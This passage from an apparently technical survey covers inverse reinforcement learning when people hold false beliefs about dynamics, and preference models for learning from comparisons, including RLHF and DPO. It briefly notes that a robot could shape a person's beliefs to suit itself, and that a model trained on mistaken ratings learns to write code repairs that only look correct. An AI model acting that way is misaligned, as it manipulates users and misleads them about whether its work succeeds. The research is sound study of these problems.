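In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman and colleagues jointly estimate the reward, the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics, and the true dynamics by finding the combination that makes the recorded actions and next states most probable. Their algorithm starts from a rough estimate. It then repeatedly solves the soft Bellman equations, computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the demonstrator's choice probabilities, and adjusts the parameters to make the recorded data more probable.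 This general form of the method allows the demonstrator to be wrong about the dynamics.

In their experiments, however, Herman and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator knew the true dynamics. They mainly wanted to learn from fewer demonstrations. For example, if an expert keeps walking round a forest, the agent can infer that the forest is hard to cross, even though nobody has tried to cross it.

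Their test used satellite images divided into squares. A simulated traveller moved in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time on open ground and 30 per cent of the time in forest. The program had to learn two reward weights and 45 numbers describing the dynamics. It needed far fewer demonstrations than standard methods to predict the traveller's behaviour well, and its estimates transferred better to a second image. But this version of the method assumes that the human has no false beliefs, so it can't detect any.

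On their grid with confused users, Reddy and colleagues tried a variant that allowed the beliefs to differ from the truth. It did better than chance but much worse than their own method. Their method also had demonstrations from tasks with known rewards, so the comparison does not show that the algorithm itself is better.

A compromise is to treat accurate beliefs as likely but not certain. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the average over the recorded steps of

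$$\log \pi_H(a_t \mid s_t) + \lambda \log T_H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The number $\lambda$ expresses how accurate the researcher expects the person's model to be. At $\lambda = 0$, the actual events have no influence on the estimated beliefs, and as $\lambda$ grows, the beliefs must fit those events more closely. Wei and colleagues liken Herman's method to their own with a very weak prior. This comparison fits the general form of Herman's method, in which $T_H$ is free, but the experiments set $T_H$ equal to $T$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$.

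With a weak prior, the agent can make the demonstrator's actions seem sensible by assuming that the demonstrator was unrealistically optimistic about their effects. In one simulation, an expert walked across a grid of 25 squares from one corner to the opposite one, which held all the reward. With a weak prior ($\lambda = 0.001$), the estimated dynamics included impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal, and the agent assigned substantial rewards to squares far from it. With stronger priors ($\lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 10$), the estimated dynamics included fewer impossible moves, and the agent assigned high rewards only to squares close to the goal.

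A strong prior also makes the agent's own policy more robust, so it still works in the real environment when the agent has little data. The prior keeps $T_H$ accurate where there are recordings. Elsewhere, fitting can lower the value of whatever the agent plans to do, which makes the estimated dynamics pessimistic. The agent then learns a policy that performs well even under these dynamics, and avoids plans that work only if its guesses about places it has never seen are right.

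Wei and colleagues tested their two algorithms on three simulated bodies that had to run or hop, with three sets of recordings for each. Given ten expert demonstrations, one or the other algorithm did best in six of the nine cases and nearly matched the best method in two more. However, the experts had no false beliefs, and Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a prior for biased people to future work.

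The choice of $\lambda$ determines what the agent concludes about the frightened walker. Suppose the recordings include 100 safe crossings by other people. With $\lambda = 1$, which suits an expert, the prior odds are $1/0.9^{100}$, or about 38,000 to 1, that the walker believes the edge is safe rather than 10 per cent risky. Fear and dislike predict the walker's choices equally well, so an agent with no firm expectations about the reward wrongly concludes that the walker dislikes the edge, when the walker in fact overestimates the danger. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the odds are only 1.1 to 1, and the agent stays undecided.

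### Ratings of a robot's behaviour

Gong and Zhang estimate rewards and beliefs together from people's ratings of a robot. Their model assumes that people first imagine what the robot should do, given what they want and what they think it can do, and then rate how closely its behaviour matches. If $\pi_H$ is the policy they imagine, the expected rating of a recording with $n$ actions is

$$\text{highest rating} \times \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_H(a_t \mid s_t)\right)^{1/n}.$$

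Suppose the highest rating is 10 and a robot walks each of the two routes to the goal. Only the first step involves a choice, so every later step has probability 1. A walker who knows that the edge is safe would rate the edge path $10 \times 0.982^{1/3} \approx 9.9$ and the detour $10 \times 0.018^{1/7} \approx 5.6$. The frightened walker would rate the edge path $10 \times 0.0012^{1/3} \approx 1.1$ and the detour almost 10. A side effect of averaging over steps is that a single bad choice lowers the rating less in a longer recording.

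An exact calculation would have to weigh up every combination of reward and belief. Gong and Zhang's program instead approximates the answer with simpler probability distributions, a technique called variational inference. It describes the reward weights by a bell curve and the believed outcomes of each action by a separate distribution over probabilities. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a sample of reward weights and beliefs from the current distributions.
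2. For each draw, solve for the policy the person would imagine, and predict the ratings.
3. Shift the distributions towards draws that predict the actual ratings well, without moving further from the prior than the ratings justify.

To test the program, the researchers simulated raters who thought that the robot's "up" and "down" actions were reversed, or that all four directions were rotated. The introduction reports that a method that ignores such beliefs can infer the exact opposite of what somebody wants. For example, a rater who wants the robot at the top of the grid, and thinks "down" moves it up, rates "down" highly. An agent that assumes the rater understands the actions concludes that the rater wants the robot at the bottom.

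Gong and Zhang also ran a study in which they changed a coffee-serving robot's appearance to give participants false ideas of what it could do. They report that their method recovered people's true preferences in both tests. But the model assumes that raters keep their false beliefs while they watch. Someone who sees the robot choose "down" and move down may work out what the button does and rate the next recording differently.

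People also rely on beliefs about an agent when they write its reward function themselves. Sreedharan and Mechergui (2024), in *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch*, use these beliefs to explain why people specify the wrong objective. A reward function that would work for the agent they imagine may make the real one behave badly. An agent that knows what its user expected can treat the written reward as evidence of the user's wishes, much as Gong and Zhang treat ratings.

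### Learning how a person plans

People also make bad choices for reasons other than false beliefs, and an agent that looks only for false beliefs may misread those choices. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An agent that attributes this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

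Shah and colleagues train a neural network to imitate the person's planning rather than choosing an explanation in advance. The network takes the true dynamics and a reward function and returns a policy. It treats a false belief about the dynamics as part of the planning process, where the belief systematically distorts the true probabilities. The network's structure resembles repeated Bellman updates. Because its output changes smoothly with its input, the agent can also infer the reward by adjusting it until the predicted policy matches the observed one.

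An unrestricted planner is compatible with every reward, so the researchers assume that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. They also assume either that the agent knows the rewards in some tasks or, if it knows none, that the person is close to optimal. In the first case, the agent trains the planner on the tasks with known rewards and then infers the other rewards. In the second, it trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

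They tested both versions on simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 grids. Each version received 8,000 policies, and the version with known rewards used 7,000 of them to train the planner. The score was the reward an agent would get by planning with the inferred reward, as a share of the largest possible reward. The table compares the two versions with the same kind of network trained on a fixed assumption.

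| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann-rational | Planner learned, some rewards known | Planner learned, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Overconfident and noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Impatient without foreseeing it, and noisy | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |

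An overconfident demonstrator has a false model of the dynamics, in which each action's most likely outcome has too high a probability. For such demonstrators, learning the planner was hardly better than using the more suitable fixed assumption, and sometimes worse. Learning the planner helped most when demonstrators had inconsistent time preferences. Its main advantage was that the researchers didn't have to know in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy.

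The network was a source of error. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent, while the learned planners scored between 86 and 89 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. But the exact planner was also unreliable when its assumption was wrong, scoring 97.5 per cent for the overconfident demonstrator and 8.7 per cent for the noisy overconfident one. It averaged 71.9 per cent, less than either learned planner.

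The experiment also illustrates why accurate predictions of behaviour are weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct. When the researchers left out the initial training on an optimal agent, the program's accuracy in predicting an optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids rose from 64 to 72 per cent, but the score of its inferred rewards fell from 88.5 to 2.6 per cent. Without the assumption that the demonstrator was good at the task, the program found a planner and a reward that together fitted the behaviour but were both wrong.

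### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists have a related aim, but they are interested in the beliefs themselves, because knowing what an animal thinks its environment is like may help to explain what its brain computes. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applied the idea to foraging. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) defines a rational agent as one that acts optimally according to its own model of the task. That model may be wrong, so the agent's mistakes in the real task are evidence about it.

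Its test task was a virtual-reality game, already used in neuroscience, in which the player steers towards fireflies with incomplete information about the surroundings. Such a game can separate a belief from a preference. Suppose a player thinks the joystick moves them at 1 metre per second, but it moves them at 1.25, and they can't see how far they have gone. To reach a firefly 4 metres away, they push for 4 seconds and stop 1 metre too far. A player with an accurate model who likes to stop 1 metre past the target would do the same. With fireflies at 2 and 8 metres, the player with the false belief overshoots by 0.5 and 2 metres, while the other player overshoots by 1 metre each time.

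The separation depends on the assumption that each player has one fixed speed in mind and one preferred stopping distance. Inverse rational control makes assumptions of this kind by describing the task with a limited set of parameters. Some concern what the player wants, and others concern how the player thinks the task works. The 2020 version of *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* proceeds as follows:

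1. Train a family of artificial players, so that for any parameter values there is a player who acts optimally for somebody with those beliefs and rewards. Each player sees only part of the situation and keeps track of what it can't see.
2. Record the behaviour of the player under study.
3. Search for the parameter values whose artificial player makes this behaviour most probable.

The training takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once, before the researchers look at any behaviour. In a test on a simulated player whose true parameters the researchers knew, the method recovered both the rewards and the assumed dynamics. The method is harder to check on an animal, because researchers can't directly observe what the animal believes.

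Animals also learn, which adds another difficulty. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi et al., 2026) allows rewards to change over time. Its method inferred that mice hunting crickets switched between a few objectives, and it tracked gradual changes in the rewards of mice learning a labyrinth. But a mouse in a new labyrinth is also learning where the passages lead. Unless a method allows for this, it may attribute a change in behavior to new rewards when the mouse has only learned more about the layout.

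Errors in a model of hidden states also limit how accurately a reward can be inferred from feedback. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) proves an upper bound on the error in an inferred reward. One term of the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of human judgements. Another is proportional to the error in the beliefs about hidden states that an inexact model produces, so more judgements can't bring the bound to zero while those beliefs are wrong.

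### When the human and the agent act together

In all the methods so far, the agent infers first and acts later. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combines inference and action in a game between a human and a robot. The next state depends on both players' actions, through $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, and both players receive the same reward. Only the human can observe the parameter $\theta$ that determines the reward function. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the human wants and the human a reason to make it clear.

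The definition contains only one set of dynamics, which both players use to plan. The human knows everything the robot knows, and $\theta$ as well. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the human's full information to speed up the calculation without losing the optimal solution. Their method avoids the search that earlier solutions required over every rule that assigns a human action to each possible reward. With four actions and ten possible rewards, there are about a million such rules.

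Malik and colleagues' method also allows for humans who are not fully rational, so a robot that already knew $T_H$ could perhaps take it into account. But the game gives the robot no way to discover a false belief, and it may even make the misunderstanding worse. In the larger problems they solved, the human chose actions to teach the robot, and the robot interpreted them as teaching. A robot that interpreted the frightened walker this way would take the detour as a deliberate message that the edge is bad.

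Acting together can still correct a false belief if the robot's actions show the human something new. Suppose the walker thinks it equally likely that the edge is safe and that every crossing carries a 10 per cent risk. The expected risk is 5 per cent, so the edge path seems worth $7 - 0.05 \times 107 = 1.65$ and the walker prefers the detour. Taking the detour teaches the walker nothing about the edge. If the robot also takes the detour because it infers that the walker dislikes the edge, neither ever sees evidence against the belief.

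Now let the robot cross the edge while the walker watches. After $n$ safe crossings, the walker's probability that the edge is risky is

$$\frac{0.9^{n}}{1 + 0.9^{n}}.$$

After five crossings, the probability has fallen from 50 to 37 per cent. The expected risk is then 3.7 per cent, so the edge path seems worth slightly more than 3 and the walker begins to prefer it. A walker who dislikes the edge would keep taking the detour, so the robot also learns which explanation was right.

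The walker will still believe the edge is dangerous if they don't see the crossings, are certain of the risk, or think robots grip better than people. Telling the walker that the edge is safe would be quicker, if they believe it.

The robot must also remember when the human made each choice. The walker's early detours reflect a fear that the later walks don't, so a single fixed $T_H$ would misrepresent both periods. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) lets the human's model change continuously during an interaction, and studies how a robot can influence the change. A robot could use this influence to correct people's mistakes, but it could also use it to make their beliefs more convenient for itself.

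A robot can also choose its behaviour to learn about the human. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies a robot that must work with a partner without knowing their shared reward, and proves that some environments are ideal for learning it. As with demonstrations in several environments, the robot can interpret the partner's responses correctly only if it knows how the partner understands each situation.

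The table compares the main methods by what they assume, what data they need and when they fail.

| Method | Assumption | Data needed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | The agent knows the rewards in practice tasks, and $T_H$ stays the same | Actions in several practice tasks, then in the new task | The person wants something else in practice, or $T_H$ needs many parameters |
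| Herman and colleagues, as tested | The person knows the true dynamics | Actions and the states that followed | The person has a false belief |
| Wei and colleagues | The person's model is accurate to a degree set by $\lambda$ | Expert demonstrations, and recordings of what actions lead to | A high $\lambda$ turns false beliefs into rewards, and a low one lets unrealistic hopes replace rewards |
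| Gong and Zhang | Ratings measure how closely the robot does what the person would expect | Ratings of recorded behaviour | People rate in another way, or change their beliefs while watching |
| Shah and colleagues, some rewards known | The person plans in the same way in similar tasks | Thousands of policies, most with known rewards | The person's biases differ between tasks, or the network plans too inaccurately |
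| Shah and colleagues, no rewards known | The person also plans nearly optimally | Thousands of policies, and simulated optimal behaviour | The person is far from optimal |
| Inverse rational control | The person or animal acts optimally under a model with a limited set of parameters | Repeated trials in varied conditions | The real belief is not among the models considered |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Both players know the true dynamics | Interaction between the human and the robot | The human has a false belief that the robot doesn't know about |

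## How preference is formalised in learning from comparisons

People can also show what they want by judging behaviour they couldn't perform themselves. Hardly anybody could make a simulated robot do a backflip by controlling its joints, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. To learn from such judgements, a program needs a formula that links what a person wants to the person's answers. Researchers have proposed several formulas, which can lead to different conclusions from the same answers.

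### From an ordering to a probability

In its simplest form, a preference is an ordering of options. The notation $A \succeq B$ means that a person likes option $A$ at least as much as option $B$. Economists usually assume that the ordering is complete, so that the person can rank any two options, and transitive, so that $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$ together imply $A \succeq C$. For a finite list of options, these assumptions guarantee that there is a utility function $u$, which gives each option a number such that $u(A) \ge u(B)$ exactly when $A \succeq B$. Only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same preferences as utilities of 1, 2 and 100.

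An agent that has to weigh risks needs to know the sizes of the gaps too. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern obtained them from preferences between lotteries. For instance, if somebody is indifferent between $B$ for certain and a coin toss between $A$ and $C$, the utility of $B$ lies halfway between the other two. Learning from comparisons usually gets the sizes from the inconsistency of people's answers instead. It relies on a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

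$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(u(A))}{\exp(u(A)) + \exp(u(B))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[u(A) - u(B)]\right)}.$$

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and $\beta = 1$. If people choose $A$ over $B$ 75 per cent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and the utility of $A$ exceeds that of $B$ by $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. If they choose $B$ over $C$ equally often, the rule predicts odds of 9 to 1 for $A$ over $C$, or 90 per cent.

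The Bradley–Terry rule adds several assumptions to a plain ordering:

- Only the difference in utility affects the answer, so a pair that is hard to compare counts the same as an easy pair with the same difference.
- Each answer is independent of the other answers and of any other options.
- Everyone who answers has the same utility function.
- Mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference grows.

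### Training a machine on comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this rule to teach neural networks tasks without showing them the scoring rule. Three processes ran side by side:

1. A policy acted in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn as much estimated reward as possible.
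2. The program cut segments of one or two seconds from the recordings and showed them to a person in pairs. The person picked the better one, called them equal, or said they couldn't compare them.
3. A second network, the reward model, adjusted its estimate $\hat{r}$ to make the person's answers as probable as possible.

The reward model assigns a number to each observation-action pair, and the sum of these numbers over a segment replaces $u$ in the Bradley–Terry rule. An answer of "equal" counts as half a vote for each segment. The program discards pairs of segments that the person couldn't compare.

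Christiano and colleagues changed the rule by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the right answer is. If the original rule gives a probability $P$, the program predicts $0.9P + 0.05$, which never exceeds 95 per cent. A single mistake on an easy pair therefore distorts the estimated reward less.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The comparisons had to continue throughout training. In Pong, when the program used only early comparisons, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

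In the driving game Enduro, human raters tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, though the game gave points only for passing one. The program trained on their answers did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the game's score. The raters seem to have judged a segment partly by what it was leading to.

### Partial return and regret

The sum that Christiano and colleagues used is the partial return of a segment $\sigma$:

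$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $n$ is the number of actions. It leaves out everything that happens after the segment ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose scoring a segment by its regret instead:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \left[V^{*}(s_t) - Q^{*}(s_t, a_t)\right] = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^{*}(s_t, a_t).$$

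Regret is the total value lost in a segment by taking its actions instead of the best available ones. It is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. The negative of regret is used as the utility in the Bradley–Terry rule.

Suppose a rater knows that the cliff edge is safe and sees the first two steps of each of the walker's routes. Each step has a reward of −1, so both segments have a partial return of −2. But after those two steps, the walker is one step from the goal on the edge path, with a remaining return of $10 - 1 = 9$, and five steps from it on the detour, with a remaining return of $10 - 5 = 5$.

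| First two steps of | Partial return | Value still to come | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge path | −2 | 9 | 0 |
| Detour | −2 | 5 | 4 |

All of the detour's regret comes from its first step, where the walker had a choice. A rater who judges by partial return picks each segment half the time, while one who judges by regret picks the edge path 98 per cent of the time. If both segments ran to the goal, their partial returns would be 7 and 3, and the two scores would predict the same answers. Knox and colleagues show that the scores agree in this way whenever two segments start in the same state, finish the task and involve no chance.

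The scores can also rank two segments in opposite orders. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because only the scrape has been penalised so far. The second car has the lower regret, and most people would presumably prefer it too.

Partial return and regret also differ when outcomes depend on chance. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying it was still a bad decision, so its regret is positive. Someone who judges by outcomes would prefer the winning ticket to no ticket, and regret can't represent that preference. Knox and colleagues also define a variant that adds the partial return to the value of the final state and subtracts the value of the initial state, so a lucky outcome raises the score. The bootstrapped return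 in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) is similar but uses the person's own estimate of what will follow.

### Which score fits people's answers

To compare the two scores, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, hitting a sheep costs 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks add or subtract small amounts. The researchers taught participants these amounts, let them drive the van, and then asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

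They measured how well each score predicted people's answers by the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to those answers. Lower is better, and random guessing scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 54 and 57 per cent for the answers people gave. Regret was the better predictor, but much of the variation remained unexplained. In a second test, which used pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that moved the van into a better position.

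When the program had few answers, rewards inferred with the regret formula also led to near-optimal driving more often than those inferred with partial return. With many answers, both formulas worked well. The researchers had collected extra pairs to help partial return, which otherwise produced policies worse than random driving.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) again found that people's preferences tended to follow regret without any prompting. The two studies share researchers and use similar games, so the second is not a fully independent check. Because participants in both studies learned the rules and rewards before they judged anything, the result applies to people whose model of the environment is close to correct.

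### What each score can reveal

A score that describes people's preferences badly could still be worth using if comparisons based on it revealed more about the reward. Knox and colleagues therefore asked what an agent could learn if people followed each score exactly and the agent had unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments.

If preferences are modelled by regret, the human's answers always determine which policies are optimal, because the segments with zero regret rank highest and together contain every optimal action in every state. With partial return, the answers can fail to do this in three situations.

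Suppose the answers contain no noise, and the choice is between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that either wins $w$ or loses 10, with equal probability. The risk is worth taking only if $w$ is more than 10. But someone who always picks the higher partial return ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether $w$ is 9 or 11. Someone who always picks the lower regret prefers the safe action to both outcomes of the risk when $w = 9$, and prefers both outcomes to the safe action when $w = 11$.

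The second situation is a task that can take different numbers of steps. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the partial return of every two-step segment by 4, so comparisons between these segments don't change. But the edge path is now worth $7 + 3 \times 2 = 13$ and the detour $3 + 7 \times 2 = 17$, so the agent prefers the longer route. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes from their tasks. Another remedy is to let segments continue after the task ends and fix the reward for the extra steps at zero.

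In the third situation, a segment has a single action. Its partial return is just the immediate reward, so the answers contain no information about the discount factor, even though the discount factor can change which policy is best.

The optimal policies still do not determine the reward. Potential shaping leaves every regret unchanged, so raters who judge by regret give the same answers under the plain reward and the reward shaped around the bench. Judging by partial return would reveal the difference, because the step that reaches the bench would score 4 instead of −1. Learning from regret-based preferences therefore has the same problem as learning from demonstrations in a single environment.

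### When an advantage passes for a reward

If people answer by regret but a program assumes they answer by partial return, the program learns the advantage $A^{*}$ and treats it as a reward, because both formulas add up one number per action. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*.

If the advantages are learned perfectly, mistaking them for rewards does no harm in the original environment. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so an agent that treats advantages as rewards can never total more than 0, and it reaches 0 exactly when every action is optimal. For the walker, the first step of the detour has an advantage of −4 and every other step has an advantage of 0, so the edge path correctly scores 4 more than the detour. Learning is faster than with the true reward, because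 the agent is penalised for a bad decision immediately.

But the stored advantages no longer include the reward of 10 for reaching the goal. If a new bridge shortens the detour to 2 steps, the detour becomes worth 8 and the edge path is still worth 7. An agent using the stored advantages still subtracts 4 for setting out on the detour, so it takes the edge path.

Imperfect learning causes trouble even without a new bridge. Adding a constant to every learned advantage leaves the predictions for segments of equal length unchanged, so the learned advantage of the best action in a state may end up slightly above or below 0. If the advantages around some loop add up to more than 0, the agent can gain by going round it forever. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent will try to finish the task, even when it would do better to continue. In 1,080 simulated runs, this bias correctly predicted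 which method would do better in 73 of the 75 cases where treating the advantage as a reward made a difference. Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake is usually tolerable, which may explain why partial return works so well in practice. They recommend taking the action with the highest learned advantage instead.

### One score for a whole response

When companies train language models on comparisons, the segment is usually a single action. The state $x$ is the conversation so far, and the action $y$ is the model's whole response. A rater sees two responses to the same conversation, and the reward model learns a score for each from

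$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)]\right)}.$$

Strictly speaking, the dynamics describe what the user does next, such as asking a follow-up question, acting on the advice or closing the window. Standard training leaves this out and looks for the response with the highest immediate score, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues call this choice unexplained for systems that hold long conversations. They point out that the choice is unnecessary if the score is an advantage, because the highest-scoring response is then the best whatever the discount factor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that most training of language models on human feedback still treats each response as a separate decision. To their knowledge, training on comparisons of whole conversations is not yet common.

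A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many training algorithms treat this as a second decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. The person takes no part until the response is complete, so there is nothing in these dynamics for the person and the agent to disagree about.

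The reward model gives each response a single score, which combines what the rater wants with what the rater expects to happen. Suppose a user asks for a repair to a computer program, and a repair that works is worth 10 to the rater. A short repair works half the time, so it is worth 5. A long one works 80 per cent of the time but takes effort to read, which lowers its value by 2, so it is worth 6. A rater who thinks that the short repair works 90 per cent of the time values it at 9, and prefers it to the long one 95 per cent of the time. The reward model learns to score the short repair 3 higher, but can't tell whether the rater likes short repairs or is mistaken about which ones work. A language model trained on this score learns to write repairs that look as if they work, whether or not they do.

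### Learning a policy directly

After fitting a reward model, the usual method trains the language model to get high scores without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the version before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x, y)/\alpha)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns this solution round to express the score in terms of the policy:

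$$r(x, y) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry rule. The program can therefore train the language model directly to predict the raters' answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The value of $\alpha$ determines how strongly a preference affects the output. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and raters prefer the first 75 per cent of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, the trained model's odds of producing the first rather than the second are also 3 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the odds become $3^{10}$ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. The model then almost always produces the first response, even though raters preferred the second a quarter of the time.

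Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, extend the idea to segments with several actions, and assume that people judge by regret. For an agent that gains a bonus for entropy, as in the soft Bellman equations, the advantage of an action is exactly $\alpha \log \pi^{*}(a \mid s)$. Replacing the advantages in the regret formula gives

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_{\sigma_2} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)}.$$

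If raters choose the first two steps of the edge path over those of the detour 98 per cent of the time, then with $\alpha = 1$ the best-fitting policy also takes the edge path 98 per cent of the time. The program fits this policy without calculating the value of the goal.

Hejna and colleagues prove that this method finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited comparisons from people who follow the regret formula. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged, so the method must also be made to favour actions that appear in the data. On simulated robot tasks with camera images, it matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning and ran 1.6 times faster. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a version that measures the policy against a reference model. This version reduces to direct preference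 optimisation when each segment is a single response.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that methods that skip the reward model still have to assume how people choose. Skipping it also makes a false belief harder to correct, because somebody could in principle inspect a reward model and notice an odd bonus for short repairs, whereas a policy only shows which repairs the model tends to write.

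### Raters who disagree for hidden reasons

One utility function can't describe raters who want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning combines the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

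Suppose that 60 raters rank three responses $A$, $B$, $C$ from best to worst, while 40 rank them $B$, $C$, $A$. Every rater compares every pair:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each response's total number of wins, so $B$, which has the most wins, gets the highest score, even though 60 per cent of raters prefer $A$ to each alternative. Without $C$, $A$ would have won by 60 to 40. The 60 raters who prefer $A$ could also make it win by falsely claiming to prefer $C$ to $B$, which would reduce $B$'s total to 80.

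Choosing $B$ may be reasonable, since nobody ranks it last. But the developer never chose this voting rule and may not know that the program uses it. The count also doesn't measure how much people care. It would be the same whether the 40 thought $A$ was slightly worse than $B$ or thought $A$ was dangerous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that raters disagree. In their experiments with a language model, using these ranges cautiously made the model less likely to comply with harmful requests that users had disguised to get past its training. But a range doesn't show why raters disagree. Forty raters who fear the cliff and 60 who know it is safe may want the same thing, and then correcting the 40 raters' mistaken belief would be better than counting votes.

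### Preferences that go round in circles

Groups can also have preferences that no set of scores can represent. If three equal groups of raters rank the responses $A, B, C$; $B, C, A$; and $C, A, B$, then two thirds of raters prefer $A$ to $B$, two thirds prefer $B$ to $C$, and two thirds prefer $C$ to $A$. The Bradley–Terry rule gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair. Individuals can have circular preferences too. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky found people who chose the gamble with the larger prize when the probabilities of winning were similar, but the gamble with the higher probability when they were far apart.

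One reply is that a person who notices such a circle has a reason to give it up, because someone could charge them a small fee for each exchange and lead them back to where they started. That reply doesn't help with groups, whose preferences can be circular even when each member's are consistent. Rémi Munos and colleagues, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), drop the scores. Their program learns the probability that people prefer one response to another, then looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against any other policy's. In the example, that policy picks each response a third of the time. But the method still treats the raters' answers as the standard, so it copies their false beliefs just as a reward model does.

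### Preferences formed by the question

A more basic objection is that people may not have a preference until somebody asks, in which case the wording of the question may partly create the answer. Dandekar and colleagues cite psychological work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic on preferences that form during questioning.

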